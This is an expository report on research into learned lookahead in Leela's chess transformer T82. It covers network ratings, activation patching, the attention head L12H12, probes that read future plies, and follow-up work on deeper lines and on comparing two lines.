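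Neither study isolated moves chosen without any calculation, because players who think aloud can still calculate silently before they name a candidate. Gobet recalls de Groot's remark that Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. A judgement made in five seconds is closer to pure recognition, but the remark is about Euwe's understanding of the position, not his choice of move.

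### The strength of one forward pass

Jenner and colleagues wrote that T82 reaches a rating over 2600 on Lichess, a free chess website. According to their appendix, the rating belongs to LazyBot, a bot that plays with the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network, and it applies to blitz and rapid games. They expected T82 to be somewhat stronger, and placed this level clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs.

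Sandmann and colleagues put T82 itself on Lichess, where it reached ratings of 2306 in bullet (games of about a minute per player), 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. They also ran a tournament between versions of the network, with 200 openings for each pairing, in which the complete network was rated 2268.

The first widely noticed network to play this well without search came from Google DeepMind. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers to predict Stockfish's evaluations. They reported a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 for the largest, which has 270 million parameters. It evaluates every legal move and plays the one with the best value, which takes about twenty evaluations in a typical position rather than one.

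Leela's networks have since overtaken it. Monroe and colleagues tested Leela-CF, a transformer with 191 million parameters, by playing the policy head's first choice after one pass and, separately, by evaluating every legal move with the value head. They also tested the DeepMind network and an older convolutional Leela network about the same size as Leela-CF. The table also gives the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles that each network solved. Sandmann and colleagues used the same puzzle set for T82.

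| Network | How it chooses | Rating | Where | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LazyBot's network | Policy, one pass | over 2600 | Lichess blitz and rapid | – |
| T82 | Policy, one pass | 2306 / 2099 / 2237 | Lichess bullet / blitz / rapid | – |
| T82 | Policy, one pass | 2268 | Network tournament, Sandmann and colleagues | 88.6% |
| DeepMind, 270M | Value of every move | 2895 | Lichess blitz | – |
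| DeepMind, 270M | Value of every move | 2299 | Network tournament, Monroe and colleagues | 94.2% |
| Leela convolutional, 195M | Policy, one pass | 2096 | Same | 82.1% |
| Leela-CF, 191M | Policy, one pass | 2374 | Same | 93.5% |
| Leela-CF, 191M | Value of every move | 2466 | Same | 97.2% |

With one pass, Leela-CF is rated about 75 points higher than the DeepMind network with some twenty evaluations, and it uses less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. Each rating has a margin of error of about 36 points, so the lead is probably real but may be small.

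### Why the numbers don't line up

The DeepMind network's two ratings, 2895 and 2299, reflect different scales rather than a 600-point difference in skill. Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a tournament would leave every prediction unchanged. Each pool of players therefore needs a starting point, which varies from pool to pool. New Lichess players start at 1500. Monroe and colleagues fixed the DeepMind network at 2299, the value its makers had reported for their own tournament, and rated everyone else relative to it. Sandmann and colleagues anchored their scale to a Leela network from the same DeepMind study, at 2292.

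The two tournaments can therefore be roughly compared. T82 at 2268 and Leela-CF at 2374 are about 100 points apart, so Leela-CF should score about 65% in a match. Neither rating is comparable to Kasparov's 2682, which comes from games between people and is on the scale of the international chess federation, FIDE. A Lichess rating of 2600 also doesn't show that a network plays at grandmaster level, although FIDE requires only 2500 for that title.

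T82's Lichess ratings depend on the pool of players it faces as well as on the quality of its moves. The network does exactly the same computation in bullet, blitz and rapid, but its ratings in the three differ by up to 207 points. Its opponents' thinking time can't fully explain these differences, because its rapid rating is higher than its blitz rating. If only time mattered, its rating should be highest in bullet, where human opponents have the least time, and lowest in rapid. Differences between the opponents in each pool, or chance, must matter as well.

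The way a network picks its moves matters even more. In Sandmann and colleagues' tournament, T82 was rated 2268 when it always played its most probable move, and 1367 when it drew moves at random according to their probabilities. A random draw seldom produces a terrible move, but over forty moves it will probably happen at least once. On Lichess, Sandmann's team drew the first five moves of each game at random in this way to vary the openings. This may explain part of the gap between T82 and LazyBot, as may the differences in networks and opponents. We can't tell from the available results how much each contributed.

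### What equal strength leaves open

The ratings show that a computation of fixed length, with no tree of positions outside the network, is enough to beat most chess players. Any lookahead inside T82 has to fit into 15 rounds of moving information between squares, so the network can't examine thousands of positions one after another the way the full engine does.

The network's results without search do not establish that it plays by recognition. Psychologists can argue that people rely on recognition when they play fast, because human calculation is slow. Nobody has shown a similar speed limit for a network, which could follow several lines in parallel in a few milliseconds. The nearest equivalent of time pressure for T82 would be to stop it at an earlier layer. Its play is much weaker there, but that would not show what the missing layers compute.

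A rating also combines results from many kinds of position, so two players can have the same rating but different strengths. In Monroe and colleagues' results, their convolutional Leela network solved 82.1% of the puzzles with one pass, while a small DeepMind network of 9 million parameters solved 86.2%. The Leela network still had the higher tournament rating, 2096 against 2044, though this gap is within the margin of error. A blitz player and a network using one forward pass could differ in the same way despite equal ratings, and comparing the positions where they fail would reveal more about how they choose moves than comparing their ratings.

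Leela-CF can play the policy head's first choice, or it can play out each legal move and evaluate the result, which is a search one ply deep. The search raised its rating by 92 points and cut the share of unsolved puzzles from 6.5% to 2.8%. This suggests that the policy head doesn't capture everything the search finds in a single pass. The network's first choice, like the first move of the experts in Moxley and colleagues' study, can be improved by looking ahead.

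## The 2024 experiments that found future moves inside Leela's network

After each of its 15 layers, T82 has a vector of 768 numbers for every square of the board. One forward pass therefore produces more than 700,000 numbers, too many to search for a future move without some idea of where to look. The policy head scores a move using only the final vectors of its source and target squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on those moves' source and target squares. In the three-ply puzzle, where White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4, the vector at d4 or h4 should then contain information about the rook move before the knight has moved.

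Their paper first appeared in June 2024. The version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held later that year, kept all the main figures and added results for the value head. It also changed the description of the findings from an "existence proof" to "clear evidence" of learned lookahead.

### Choosing the puzzles

Lichess publishes millions of puzzles that its software extracts from human games. Each puzzle includes its principal variation, and only one move keeps the advantage of the side to move. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles whose lines were at least three plies long.

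Their early experiments on ordinary tactical puzzles gave noisy results and small effects. In Jenner and colleagues' online summary of the project, Jenner blames the puzzles, many of which a network could solve by matching patterns. The team therefore brought in a much weaker Leela network called Little Demon 2. It is convolutional and has 390,000 parameters, less than 1/250 as many as T82. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met these conditions:

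- Little Demon 2 gives every move that the solver has to play a probability of 10% or less.
- T82 gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. (When Sandmann and colleagues applied the same criteria again, they got 23,601.)

The condition applies to each of the solver's moves. The example puzzle passes only if Little Demon 2 gives rook to h4 a probability of no more than 10%, even after the knight and the pawn have moved and the rook move is immediate mate. So the third ply in these puzzles is hard for a weak network to find even when it is given the position just before that move.

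The team kept only puzzles that T82 solves so that they would know which future move to look for. A network that fails a puzzle may be following any of many wrong lines, with no way to know which. This limits the experiments to successes. Sandmann and colleagues later ran the same tests on puzzles where T82 drops the winning move in its last layers, and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects.

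The condition on the opponent's reply has the same purpose. If Black had two good answers to the knight move, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single third ply to find. Because the lines are forced, the experiment can't show whether the network weighs one reply against another.

An effect in the filtered puzzles helps to explain why T82 solves hard tactical problems that Little Demon 2 does not, but it is weak evidence of how often T82 uses the same mechanism elsewhere. Jenner had the impression that the mechanisms are much rarer in random positions, and he pointed out that much of T82's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. In a podcast interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, he guessed that some lookahead always goes on inside the network but often doesn't affect the output,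 because simpler rules have already determined the move.

The filter also doesn't select specifically for lookahead. A puzzle might pass because Little Demon 2 can't look ahead, or because 390,000 parameters are too few to store the pattern that solves it. The evidence for lookahead therefore has to come from what happens inside T82. Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, but did not adjust them to make the later results stronger.

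The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second plies land on the same square, from 47% of the original 900,000 to 83% of the filtered set. The example is one of these, with both plies landing on g6. Most of them involve sacrifices, which are presumably especially hard for a weak network. Nearly all the effects below are much stronger in these puzzles than in the other 17%, so the averages mainly reflect how T82 handles sacrifices.

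### Log odds

Jenner and colleagues used log odds to measure how an intervention changes the network's choice of move. A move with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, and its log odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and log odds of 0.

Log odds suit this network because of how the policy head turns scores into probabilities. If an intervention lowers the score of knight to g6 by 1.88 and leaves the other scores alone, the move's log odds fall by exactly 1.88, however likely the move was before. But the drop in probability depends on the starting point. From 50%, the odds fall from 1 to $e^{-1.88} \approx 0.153$, and the probability falls to $0.153/1.153 \approx 13\%$. From 90%, the odds fall from 9 to about 1.37, and the probability falls to about 58%.

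| Fall in log odds | A move at 50% falls to | A move at 90% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 88% |
| 0.55 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 58% |

### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching uses two positions, the puzzle and a slightly altered copy in which the winning move no longer works. The researchers run the network on the altered copy and save the vector for each square at each layer. Then they run it on the puzzle, but at one layer they replace one square's vector with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers record how far the log odds of the right move fall. With 64 squares and 15 layers, each puzzle has 960 possible patches.

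A sharp fall in the log odds means the patched vector held information the network needed to find the right move. If the log odds barely change, either the vector held nothing that mattered to the choice, or what it held was the same in both positions.

If the altered copy differed from the puzzle in many ways, most of the network's vectors would change, and patching almost any of them would do damage. So Jenner's team wanted a small change that ruins the winning move for a reason that is easy to miss. For each puzzle they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it pushed T82's probability for the winning move below 10% while lowering Little Demon 2's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2, which would take a probability of 10% to about 8%. They also threw out changes that made some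 other move extremely good, such as leaving the opponent's queen where White can take it. From the rest, they chose the change that altered Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

In the example, the altered copy differs from the puzzle on h6. A piece there blocks the check from White's rook on h4 to the black king on h8, so the knight sacrifice achieves nothing. The change hardly affects Little Demon 2, but T82 no longer favours the sacrifice.

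When the researchers patch this puzzle layer by layer, the square where patching has the most effect changes. In an early layer it is h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land two plies later. In the late layers it is g6, where the knight is about to land. They had expected h6 and g6 to matter, since the difference enters the network at h6 and the policy head reads the knight move off g6, but the importance of h4 surprised them.

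The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third ply lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than that square, the first ply's target and the altered square. These effects average only 0.55.

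The comparison favours the other squares, because the researchers picked the one with the largest effect out of 61 separately for each puzzle, while the solution fixed the third-ply square in advance. Some squares in any chess position matter for general reasons, such as those around the king, and a network that relied on them without representing the future move would often show its largest effect there. It is hard to explain why the third-ply square, which the knight does not visit, has a larger effect on average than the strongest of the others unless the network is using the move that will land there. T82 therefore passes the dependence test, at least on these puzzles, because changing the information about the later move changes its choice of the first one.

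The effect varies a lot between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. He and his colleagues looked at a number of those and thought they could explain each one, but he acknowledged that this might not convince readers. In puzzles that do show an effect, he said, a small intervention often cuts the probability of the right move from 50% or 60% to around 10%, while one of the same size at a random place in the network changes nothing.

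### The missing reply

A human player who calculates the example has to consider Black's capture on g6, because the capturing pawn leaves h7 and opens the file on which the rook gives mate. Yet patching showed no special role for the square of the opponent's reply.

In the example, the reply's square can't be tested separately, because the pawn lands on the same square as the knight. In the minority of puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere, Jenner and colleagues could test its square, and it did not stand out as the third-ply square does. They offer two possible reasons. The filter keeps only puzzles with an obvious reply, so the network may need little computation to allow for it. Alternatively, the measure may not detect that computation. If an intervention removes Black's best defence from the network's computation, White's move looks no worse than before, so its log odds should not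 fall.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reanalysed the same puzzles, grouping them by which plies share a target square. He found that when the opponent's reply had its own target square, that square had no significant direct effect in any group. But probes could read the reply from the network's vectors, so the network may use it indirectly, in a way that patching one square at a time misses. Jenner also mentions an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but his team didn't study it systematically enough to include it in their paper.

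The network's lookahead, as far as anyone has measured it, differs most from a think-aloud transcript in the role of the opponent's replies. Cortlever rejected rook to b8 on his second visit because of a white reply, and took the move up again when he found that the reply failed. The experiments on T82 show the player's own later move affecting the choice of his first one, but they show little of the opponent's move in between. That could be a real difference or a limit of the method, and the published results don't settle which.

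The team had guessed that future moves would show up on their source or target squares, but nearly all of the effect is on the target squares, for the first ply as well as the third. They don't know why.

### A single attention weight

If h4 matters in layer 10 and g6 matters at the end, information must move from h4 to g6. Only attention heads move information between squares, so Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. Patching one head, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than patching any other.

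Among L12H12's 4,096 weights, the one with which the first ply's target square draws on the third ply's target square is often large. In 29.8% of the puzzles it is the largest of them all. In the example, this is the weight with which g6 takes information from h4. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. (Nothing in the network runs backwards, of course. The board has all its squares at once, and only the moves have an order.)

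They tested this by ablation, setting only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. T82 has about 1.5 million attention weights, and most interventions on them do very little, so it is remarkable that a single weight has this effect.

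The position of attention head L12H12 in the network also fits this account. The third-ply square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12 the first-ply square becomes more important. L12H12 is as important for the value head as for the policy head. Ablating it lowered the value head's log odds of winning by 0.49, although a different attention head, L14H3, mattered more.

The result leaves most puzzles unexplained, since the drop is more than 1.5 in over a tenth of them but smaller or absent in most. Jenner and colleagues say that other heads may carry information the same way. When the first and second plies land on different squares, the main result reverses, and cutting the single weight has less effect than cutting the other 4,095. Patching the whole head also has a much smaller effect in these puzzles. The team suspects that L12H12 does something else in those positions.

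The dependence is clearer in Cruz's groups of three-ply puzzles. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73 on average where the first two plies land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere, and by much less in the other groups. Where all three plies land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. Where the first two land on different squares, no single head stands out. So T82 seems to use L12H12 mainly when it gives up a piece, and the head was the most prominent in the study partly because the filter had filled the set with sacrifices. Other positions may involve less lookahead, or lookahead spread over many heads, which this method would have trouble finding.

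### Heads that follow the pieces

L12H12 brings information about the rook move to g6, but some part of the network must identify that move as worth making. To look for that part, Jenner and colleagues examined heads whose weights follow the way a piece moves. In a "knight head", for example, each square draws mainly on the squares a knight's move away. By inspecting weights in random positions, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. These make up 78 of the network's 360 heads and are spread fairly evenly over the layers. They found only a handful of queen heads and suspect that the network combines rook and bishop heads for queens. They left out kings, which rarely make the first move in these puzzles, and pawns, which capture differently from how they move.

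Such heads are unsurprising, because the network's input includes, for every square, which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move, and any chess player needs to know what attacks what. The heads surely do simpler jobs than lookahead too. The team wanted to know whether T82 also uses them for squares a piece has not reached yet, for example to compute what a rook on h4 would attack while the rook is still on d4.

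The test removes the consequences of the future move but keeps the move itself. In the example, the researchers would set to zero every weight in the rook heads that lets other squares draw on h4, except the one linking h4 to d4, where the rook stands now. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4, but it should lose the check that the rook gives from there.

The researchers took measurements only on puzzles whose principal variation is longer than three plies, because a line that ends with the third ply leaves nothing further to work out. This excludes the example, which ends in mate on the third ply. In 60% of the longer puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5.

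The researchers ran two controls, and both had small effects. The first made the same cuts around a random square, which is a weak comparison because a random square is often empty and irrelevant to the puzzle. The second, better control kept the third-ply square but cut the heads that belong to other pieces. If the square were simply important, for instance because it lies next to the enemy king, cutting its bishop and knight heads should also have a large effect when the future move is a rook move. The effect was small, which suggests that the network processes the square according to which piece will land there.

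This effect appears in 60% of puzzles, compared with somewhat over 10% for L12H12. But this intervention is far larger, cutting dozens of weights in each of more than twenty heads, and the two figures come from different sets of puzzles, so they don't show which mechanism matters more.

### Reading the third ply with a probe

Patching and ablation show that T82 relies on the information on the third-ply square, but not what that information is. To test whether it specifies the move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third ply from the network's vectors in the starting position.

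They modelled the probe on L12H12. An attention head decides how much one square should take from another by transforming both vectors and multiplying the results, and the probe does the same. It starts from $t_1$, the target square of the first ply, which the policy head supplies. It then gives every square $y$ on the board a score for being the target of the third ply, and turns the scores into probabilities:

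$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{z} e^{s_z}}, \qquad s_y = (U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1}) + c$$

Here $h_y$ is the vector of square $y$ after a given layer. $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that each reduce a vector of 768 numbers to 32, the size that Leela's own heads use. The constant $c$ is the same for every square, so it cancels out. In the example, the probe compares the vector of g6 with those of all 64 squares and should give h4 the highest score.

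A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, predicts the square the piece moves from. It uses the vector at the third ply's target square and should pick d4 in the example. For each layer, the team trained a new pair of probes, each separately, on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the other 30%.

Accuracy for the target square mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% after layer 12. That figure covers only the target square, though the paper's abstract describes it as predicting the best move two turns ahead. Random guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time.

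A fairer baseline is the same probe trained on a copy of T82 with random parameters, which reached 15%. A random network still preserves some information about where the pieces stand, and the probe can presumably learn from it that third plies tend to land on certain kinds of squares. The difference between 15% and 92% must come from what T82 learned in training. The probe, with about 49,000 numbers in its two matrices, is too simple to solve these puzzles by itself, and Little Demon 2 gives the same moves a probability of 10% or less even after the first two plies have been played.

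Such a high accuracy is possible because the filter keeps only puzzles that T82 solves, with one winning move at each of the solver's turns and a predictable reply. A quiet position with several reasonable plans might have no single third ply to predict, so the 92% doesn't measure how often T82 represents the move after its next one in an ordinary game.

Jenner told Filan that if the probe were the only evidence, he would call it suggestive and would worry about any claim about the mechanism. He would have liked to use the probe to edit the network, but this did not work well. Subtracting the direction that the probe reads often makes T82 play worse, but random changes of a similar size do as much harm. The team had also not managed to make the network prepare for a different future move by adding a direction from the probe. The probe tests whether the network represents future moves, while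 the evidence that its output depends on those representations comes from patching and ablation, which the team ran independently of the probe.

### A remembered combination

A reader who commented on Jenner's summary accepted the measurements but objected to the word "lookahead". He argued that the example puzzle is a well-known pattern, and that a network trained on enough games will learn that knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. At first the network will sometimes play the move when it doesn't work, but with more training it will learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

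A network like this needs information about h4, because the pattern holds only if the rook can safely land there, so patching h4 would damage its choice just as it damages T82's. If so, the experiments show that the network uses the right information but can't show how it reaches its move. The commenter thought the experiments could not separate the two explanations even in principle. He saw lookahead as a general procedure that would also find the exception in an unfamiliar combination.

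Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between recognising patterns and searching. A network could learn the pattern for exactly these squares, or also for their mirror image on the other side of the board. It could learn that a pawn in front of a cornered king can't really protect g6, whatever piece lands there, or that a rook mate on any file fails if something can block it. Each step covers more cases with the same machinery, and a general search algorithm is at the far end of this range. He placed T82 somewhere in the middle. His evidence for shared machinery was mainly the attention heads, which play the same role across many positions.

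I find Jenner's position more convincing on the narrow question of whether the network stores thousands of separate combinations. One weight in one head links the third-ply square to the first-ply square in puzzles with different pieces on different parts of the board, and one pair of small matrices reads the third ply in puzzles the probe was not trained on. I would not expect separately memorised combinations to use the same connections. But the commenter is right that none of this shows that T82 could handle a combination unlike any in its training. L12H12's bias toward sacrifices fits a fairly broad pattern, something like "if they take this piece, what lands where?", as well as it fits a step in a calculation.

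Jenner proposed a way to test his view. One network would learn both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, but the examples for mate prediction would leave out one tactical motif. The network would still learn to play that motif. If it looks ahead, it should follow its own moves to the mate and predict it. If it relies on patterns, it should miss the mate. Jenner expected the prediction to carry over for a narrow motif and was less sure about a broad one. He also noted that the result would depend on how much of the network the two outputs share. This weakens the test, because success could come from shared features as well as from lookahead.

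In the same exchange, the commenter wrote that in a blitz game he would play knight to g6 at once, checking the pattern's conditions without calculating anything. He sees calculation as an effort, made one move at a time, that can turn up things his experience would not have predicted. A player like this knows about the rook's move to h4 when he moves the knight, and would choose differently if the rook could not get there. He therefore passes this report's tests for representation and dependence, as T82 does on these puzzles.

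### What kind of computation it could be

Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know which algorithm the network uses. In the interview with Filan, Jenner described two that would fit their results. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as the mate on h4, and look for a first move that prepares it. Or it might consider several first moves, find a good continuation for each, and judge the moves by those continuations. The first algorithm resembles Holding's idea that a master quickly finds a goal and searches around it, and the second resembles Kotov's list of candidate moves. Patching h4 would lower the log odds of the knight move under either algorithm.

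The second algorithm would be search, which the experiments can't detect because they follow only the winning line in each puzzle. A network might examine one promising line and, if it fails, fall back on a safe-looking move that it hasn't examined. Jenner's summary uses this example to explain why the paper uses the word "lookahead" instead of "search". He strongly suspected that T82 sometimes compares lines. His team made a few puzzles by hand with two winning first moves. The network's evaluation stayed high when they disrupted one of the moves and fell only when they disrupted both. They didn't publish the trial because they had no reliable way to find many such puzzles automatically.

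## How many moves ahead the network looks, and along how many lines

The 2024 experiments covered one winning line in each puzzle, up to the third ply. Human players with time to think often look further ahead and consider several lines. Cruz used the same methods (patching, ablation and probes) on T82 to test whether it also uses information about the fifth and seventh plies, and whether it follows more than one line.

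### Labels for lines of play

T82 handles sacrifices differently from other tactics, so an average over all puzzles can hide differences between kinds of puzzle. Cruz therefore gave every puzzle a label that shows which plies land on the same square. The first ply's target square is number 1. Each later ply gets its target square's number if that square already has one, and the next unused number otherwise. Digits in odd positions are the solver's moves, and the rest are the opponent's.

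- *112* is the label of the puzzle from the beginning of this report. The knight lands on g6, the pawn captures it on g6, and the rook goes to h4.
- *123* means that all three plies land on different squares. For example, White's queen gives check on h7, the black king steps to f8, and the queen gives mate on h8.
- *11223* fits a line with two sacrifices in a row. White might give up a bishop on h7, then a knight on g5, and then bring the queen to h5.

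The labels leave out the squares the pieces move from. Cruz checked this choice by splitting the 112 puzzles according to their source squares, and patching had about the same effect in every subset.

Cruz took the three-ply and five-ply puzzles from Jenner and colleagues' set and collected about 2,200 seven-ply puzzles from the four million on Lichess. To get that many, he had to relax the filter. The weaker network could now give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious to it. T82 still had to give each of the first three plies at least 50%, but the later plies had no minimum. He analysed only groups of more than 50 puzzles, so his results omit many possible labels for long lines.

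### The fifth and seventh plies

In the puzzles labelled 1123456, a probe predicts later plies less accurately. At the seventh ply it does only slightly better than a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. Patching shows the same trend. Replacing the vector of the fifth ply's target square lowers the log odds of the right first move in most groups of five-ply puzzles, though by very different amounts. Replacing the vector of the seventh ply's target square has only a small effect in most groups.

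Cruz writes in his abstract that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead", but he counts in plies, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The evidence for the seventh ply is weak. T82 barely passes the representation and dependence tests for it, and Cruz places it close to the limit of what T82 can do. The evidence is much better for the fifth ply, the player's own third move, where T82 passes the same tests in many of these puzzles.

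Falling accuracy does not by itself show that the network stops looking ahead at a certain depth. A player who knows the first move, and predicts each later ply correctly 85% of the time when the plies before it were right, would get the line right up to the third ply 72% of the time, up to the fifth 52% and up to the seventh 38%. The relaxed filter may lower accuracy further, because in some of the seven-ply puzzles T82 might not play the listed seventh ply even if the game reached that position. The network would then have no reason to represent the move that the probe is meant to predict.

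The limit on T82's lookahead could come from what its training led it to discover rather than from its having only 15 layers. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes small transformers that had to plan internally, on a task whose depth and number of branches the experimenters could set. The networks solved most versions that were three steps deep but soon failed on deeper ones, and more layers, more attention heads or longer vectors did not help. On the deeper versions, the networks learned a rule for the next step but never found the complete multi-step method. T82 is much larger and learned a different task, so its limit may have a different cause.

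In puzzles labelled 12345, Cruz's probes read the player's fifth ply from the network more easily than the opponent's fourth. This looks unlike ordinary calculation, because someone who calculates move by move has to decide on the fourth ply before choosing the fifth. T82 may reach the fifth ply another way, for instance by working back from an attractive later move, as in one of the two algorithms Jenner suggested. A more mundane explanation is also possible. A losing side often has several equally bad replies, and the winning follow-up can be the same after all of them, which would make the fifth ply easier for any method to predict.

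### An attention head that responds to a pattern of squares

How much the fifth ply matters depends on how its target square relates to those of the two plies before it. Cruz writes these three squares as letters, and the last letter always stands for the solver's move that he is testing.

| Pattern | What happens on the board | Five-ply example | Effect of patching the fifth ply's square |
|---|---|---|---|
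| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves to a new square | 11223 | Strong |
| ABC | All three plies land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | 11233 | Almost none |

The effect follows the same order in three-ply puzzles, strongest in 112 and weakest in 122. At the seventh ply, it is still weakest in ACC but about equal in AAC and ABC.

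L12H12, the head that carries information from the third ply's square to the first ply's square, follows roughly the same patterns. Cruz set its weights to zero one at a time to see which transfers matter.

| Label | Ends in | What L12H12 mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | AAC | Moves information from the third ply's square to the first |
| 122 | ACC | No transfer from the third |
| 11223 | AAC | Moves information from the fifth to the first and to the third |
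| 11234 | ABC | Moves information from the fifth to the first, less strongly |
| 11233 | ACC | Moves information from the third to the first, none from the fifth |
| 12334 | AAC | Moves information from the third to the first (the rule predicts the fifth) |
| 12344 | ACC | No clear role (the rule predicts some transfer from the third) |
| 1123456 | ABC | Small transfer from the seventh to the first |

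The head responds to the AAC pattern at plies 1 to 3 and at plies 3 to 5, with traces of a response at plies 5 to 7. When a line contains AAC twice, as 11223 does, the later occurrence usually counts for more. Cruz found the rule by sorting results after the fact. It describes tendencies, and two labels break it.

L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. In longer lines without a mate, L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more than L12H12. It too moves information from the third ply's square to the first, but it has little effect in three-ply puzzles. Cruz describes its preferred pattern as AABCD, especially when the fifth ply returns to the first square, as in 11231. But L12H17 also has a strong effect on puzzles labelled 11222 and 12223, which do not fit his description, so it is less clear when L12H17 takes over than when L12H12 is active.

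The weak ACC result may have more to do with patching than with the network. Suppose White's rook gives check on e8, Black's bishop blocks on f8, and the rook captures it there. Black's defence and White's answer both land on f8. If an intervention damages the information on that square, the network may lose track of both moves and rate the rook check no lower than before. Jenner and colleagues gave a similar reason for finding no effect on the squares of the opponent's replies. If that applies here, T82 may look ahead in ACC lines just as it does in others, but the method can't detect it.

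### A general step or a familiar shape

Cruz says he cannot determine whether T82 is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The network uses the same attention head, L12H12, early and late in a line. This supports a general lookahead step and adds to the evidence from the 2024 experiments against separately stored combinations.

The same reuse would appear if L12H12 had learned a single geometric relation, between a square where a capture is about to happen and a square where a strong move follows. It would then respond at any point in the line without representing the order of the moves. L12H12's preference for checkmates is also evidence against a fully general step, because a step that only works out the next move should be just as useful in a line that wins a rook.

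The results also don't show a line that grows from layer to layer, as the extension test would require. A head applies all its weights at once, so the information L12H12 moves from the fifth ply's square to the third can't continue to the first through the same head. The transfer from the fifth to the first is a separate, direct link. Later heads could complete a chain, but only two layers follow. Cortlever, by comparison, reached his nine-ply line by adding moves to a shorter one he had already examined.

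If T82 extended its lines in this way, a probe should be able to decode the third ply at an earlier layer than the fifth, and the fifth earlier than the seventh. Cruz reports that accuracy generally peaks at layer 13 in the 12345 puzzles, for both the player's and the opponent's plies. This result shows no such order, though there could still be one at earlier layers.

Cruz suggests testing the network on positions unlike those in its training, or on chess with slightly changed rules. After a rule change, a network with a general step should need little retraining, because it could apply the same step to the new moves. A network that relies on learned shapes would have to learn new shapes.

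### Two lines in one position

To test whether T82 considers more than one line, Cruz needed positions in which it splits its probability between two first moves. He started with 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles and kept 609 that met these conditions, among others:

- T82 gives each of two first moves at least 30%.
- After either move, T82 gives one reply at least 70%, and then one follow-up at least 70%.
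- One of the two lines is the puzzle's solution, which is three plies long and does not end in checkmate.
- The two first plies and the two third plies land on four different squares, so that patching can tell them apart.

The altered copy of each puzzle also had to spoil both first moves, so that they stay legal but become much less likely.

Patching the target square of either first move makes the other first move more likely. This is unsurprising, because the policy head reads each move's score partly from its target square. More interestingly, patching the square where the third ply of one line would land often raises the log odds of the other line's first move, so damaging the continuation of one line often pushes T82 towards the other.

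These effects are smaller than those in puzzles with a single line, and they are largest in the groups where L12H12 is most active. The four groups in Cruz's plots contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, a total of 267 of the 609. T82 also noticeably favours one of the two moves in half to two thirds of the puzzles, which may explain why some effects are small.

T82 could produce this result by scoring each line separately, without directly comparing them. The policy head's last calculation turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. Suppose A and B have 45% each and all other moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%. The log odds of A go up by 0.73, although A's score stays the same.

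Ablation also suggests that the network processes the two lines separately. L12H12 moves information from the third ply's square to the first ply's square within each line, with little transfer between lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method and also reports parallel reasoning in Leela, and finds this consistent with the design of its policy head.

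T82 passes a modest version of the comparison test. It represents two continuations, each affects the score of its own first move, and the move with the higher score gets more probability. But the experiment does not show that the network evaluates the position at the end of either line, as a human does when deciding that one line wins a piece and the other only draws. The third-ply square might hold a cue that favours the first move without any evaluation of the resulting position. The test also gives little evidence of how often T82 weighs a second line, because Cruz selected positions in which two moves were nearly level.

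The informal trial with two winning moves that Jenner described to Filan used the value head, so it avoids the problem that move probabilities have to add up to a fixed total. Its result is closer to a comparison of outcomes, but it covered only a few handmade puzzles.

Cruz had to make his own puzzles with two different first moves that both lead to mate on the third ply after a capture on the first square, because none of the Lichess puzzles seemed to have them. In these positions, L12H12 linked squares across the two lines as well as within each one, so T82 does not always keep the lines apart. T82 also sometimes played neither mate. Cruz suspects that such positions are so rare that none appeared in its training.

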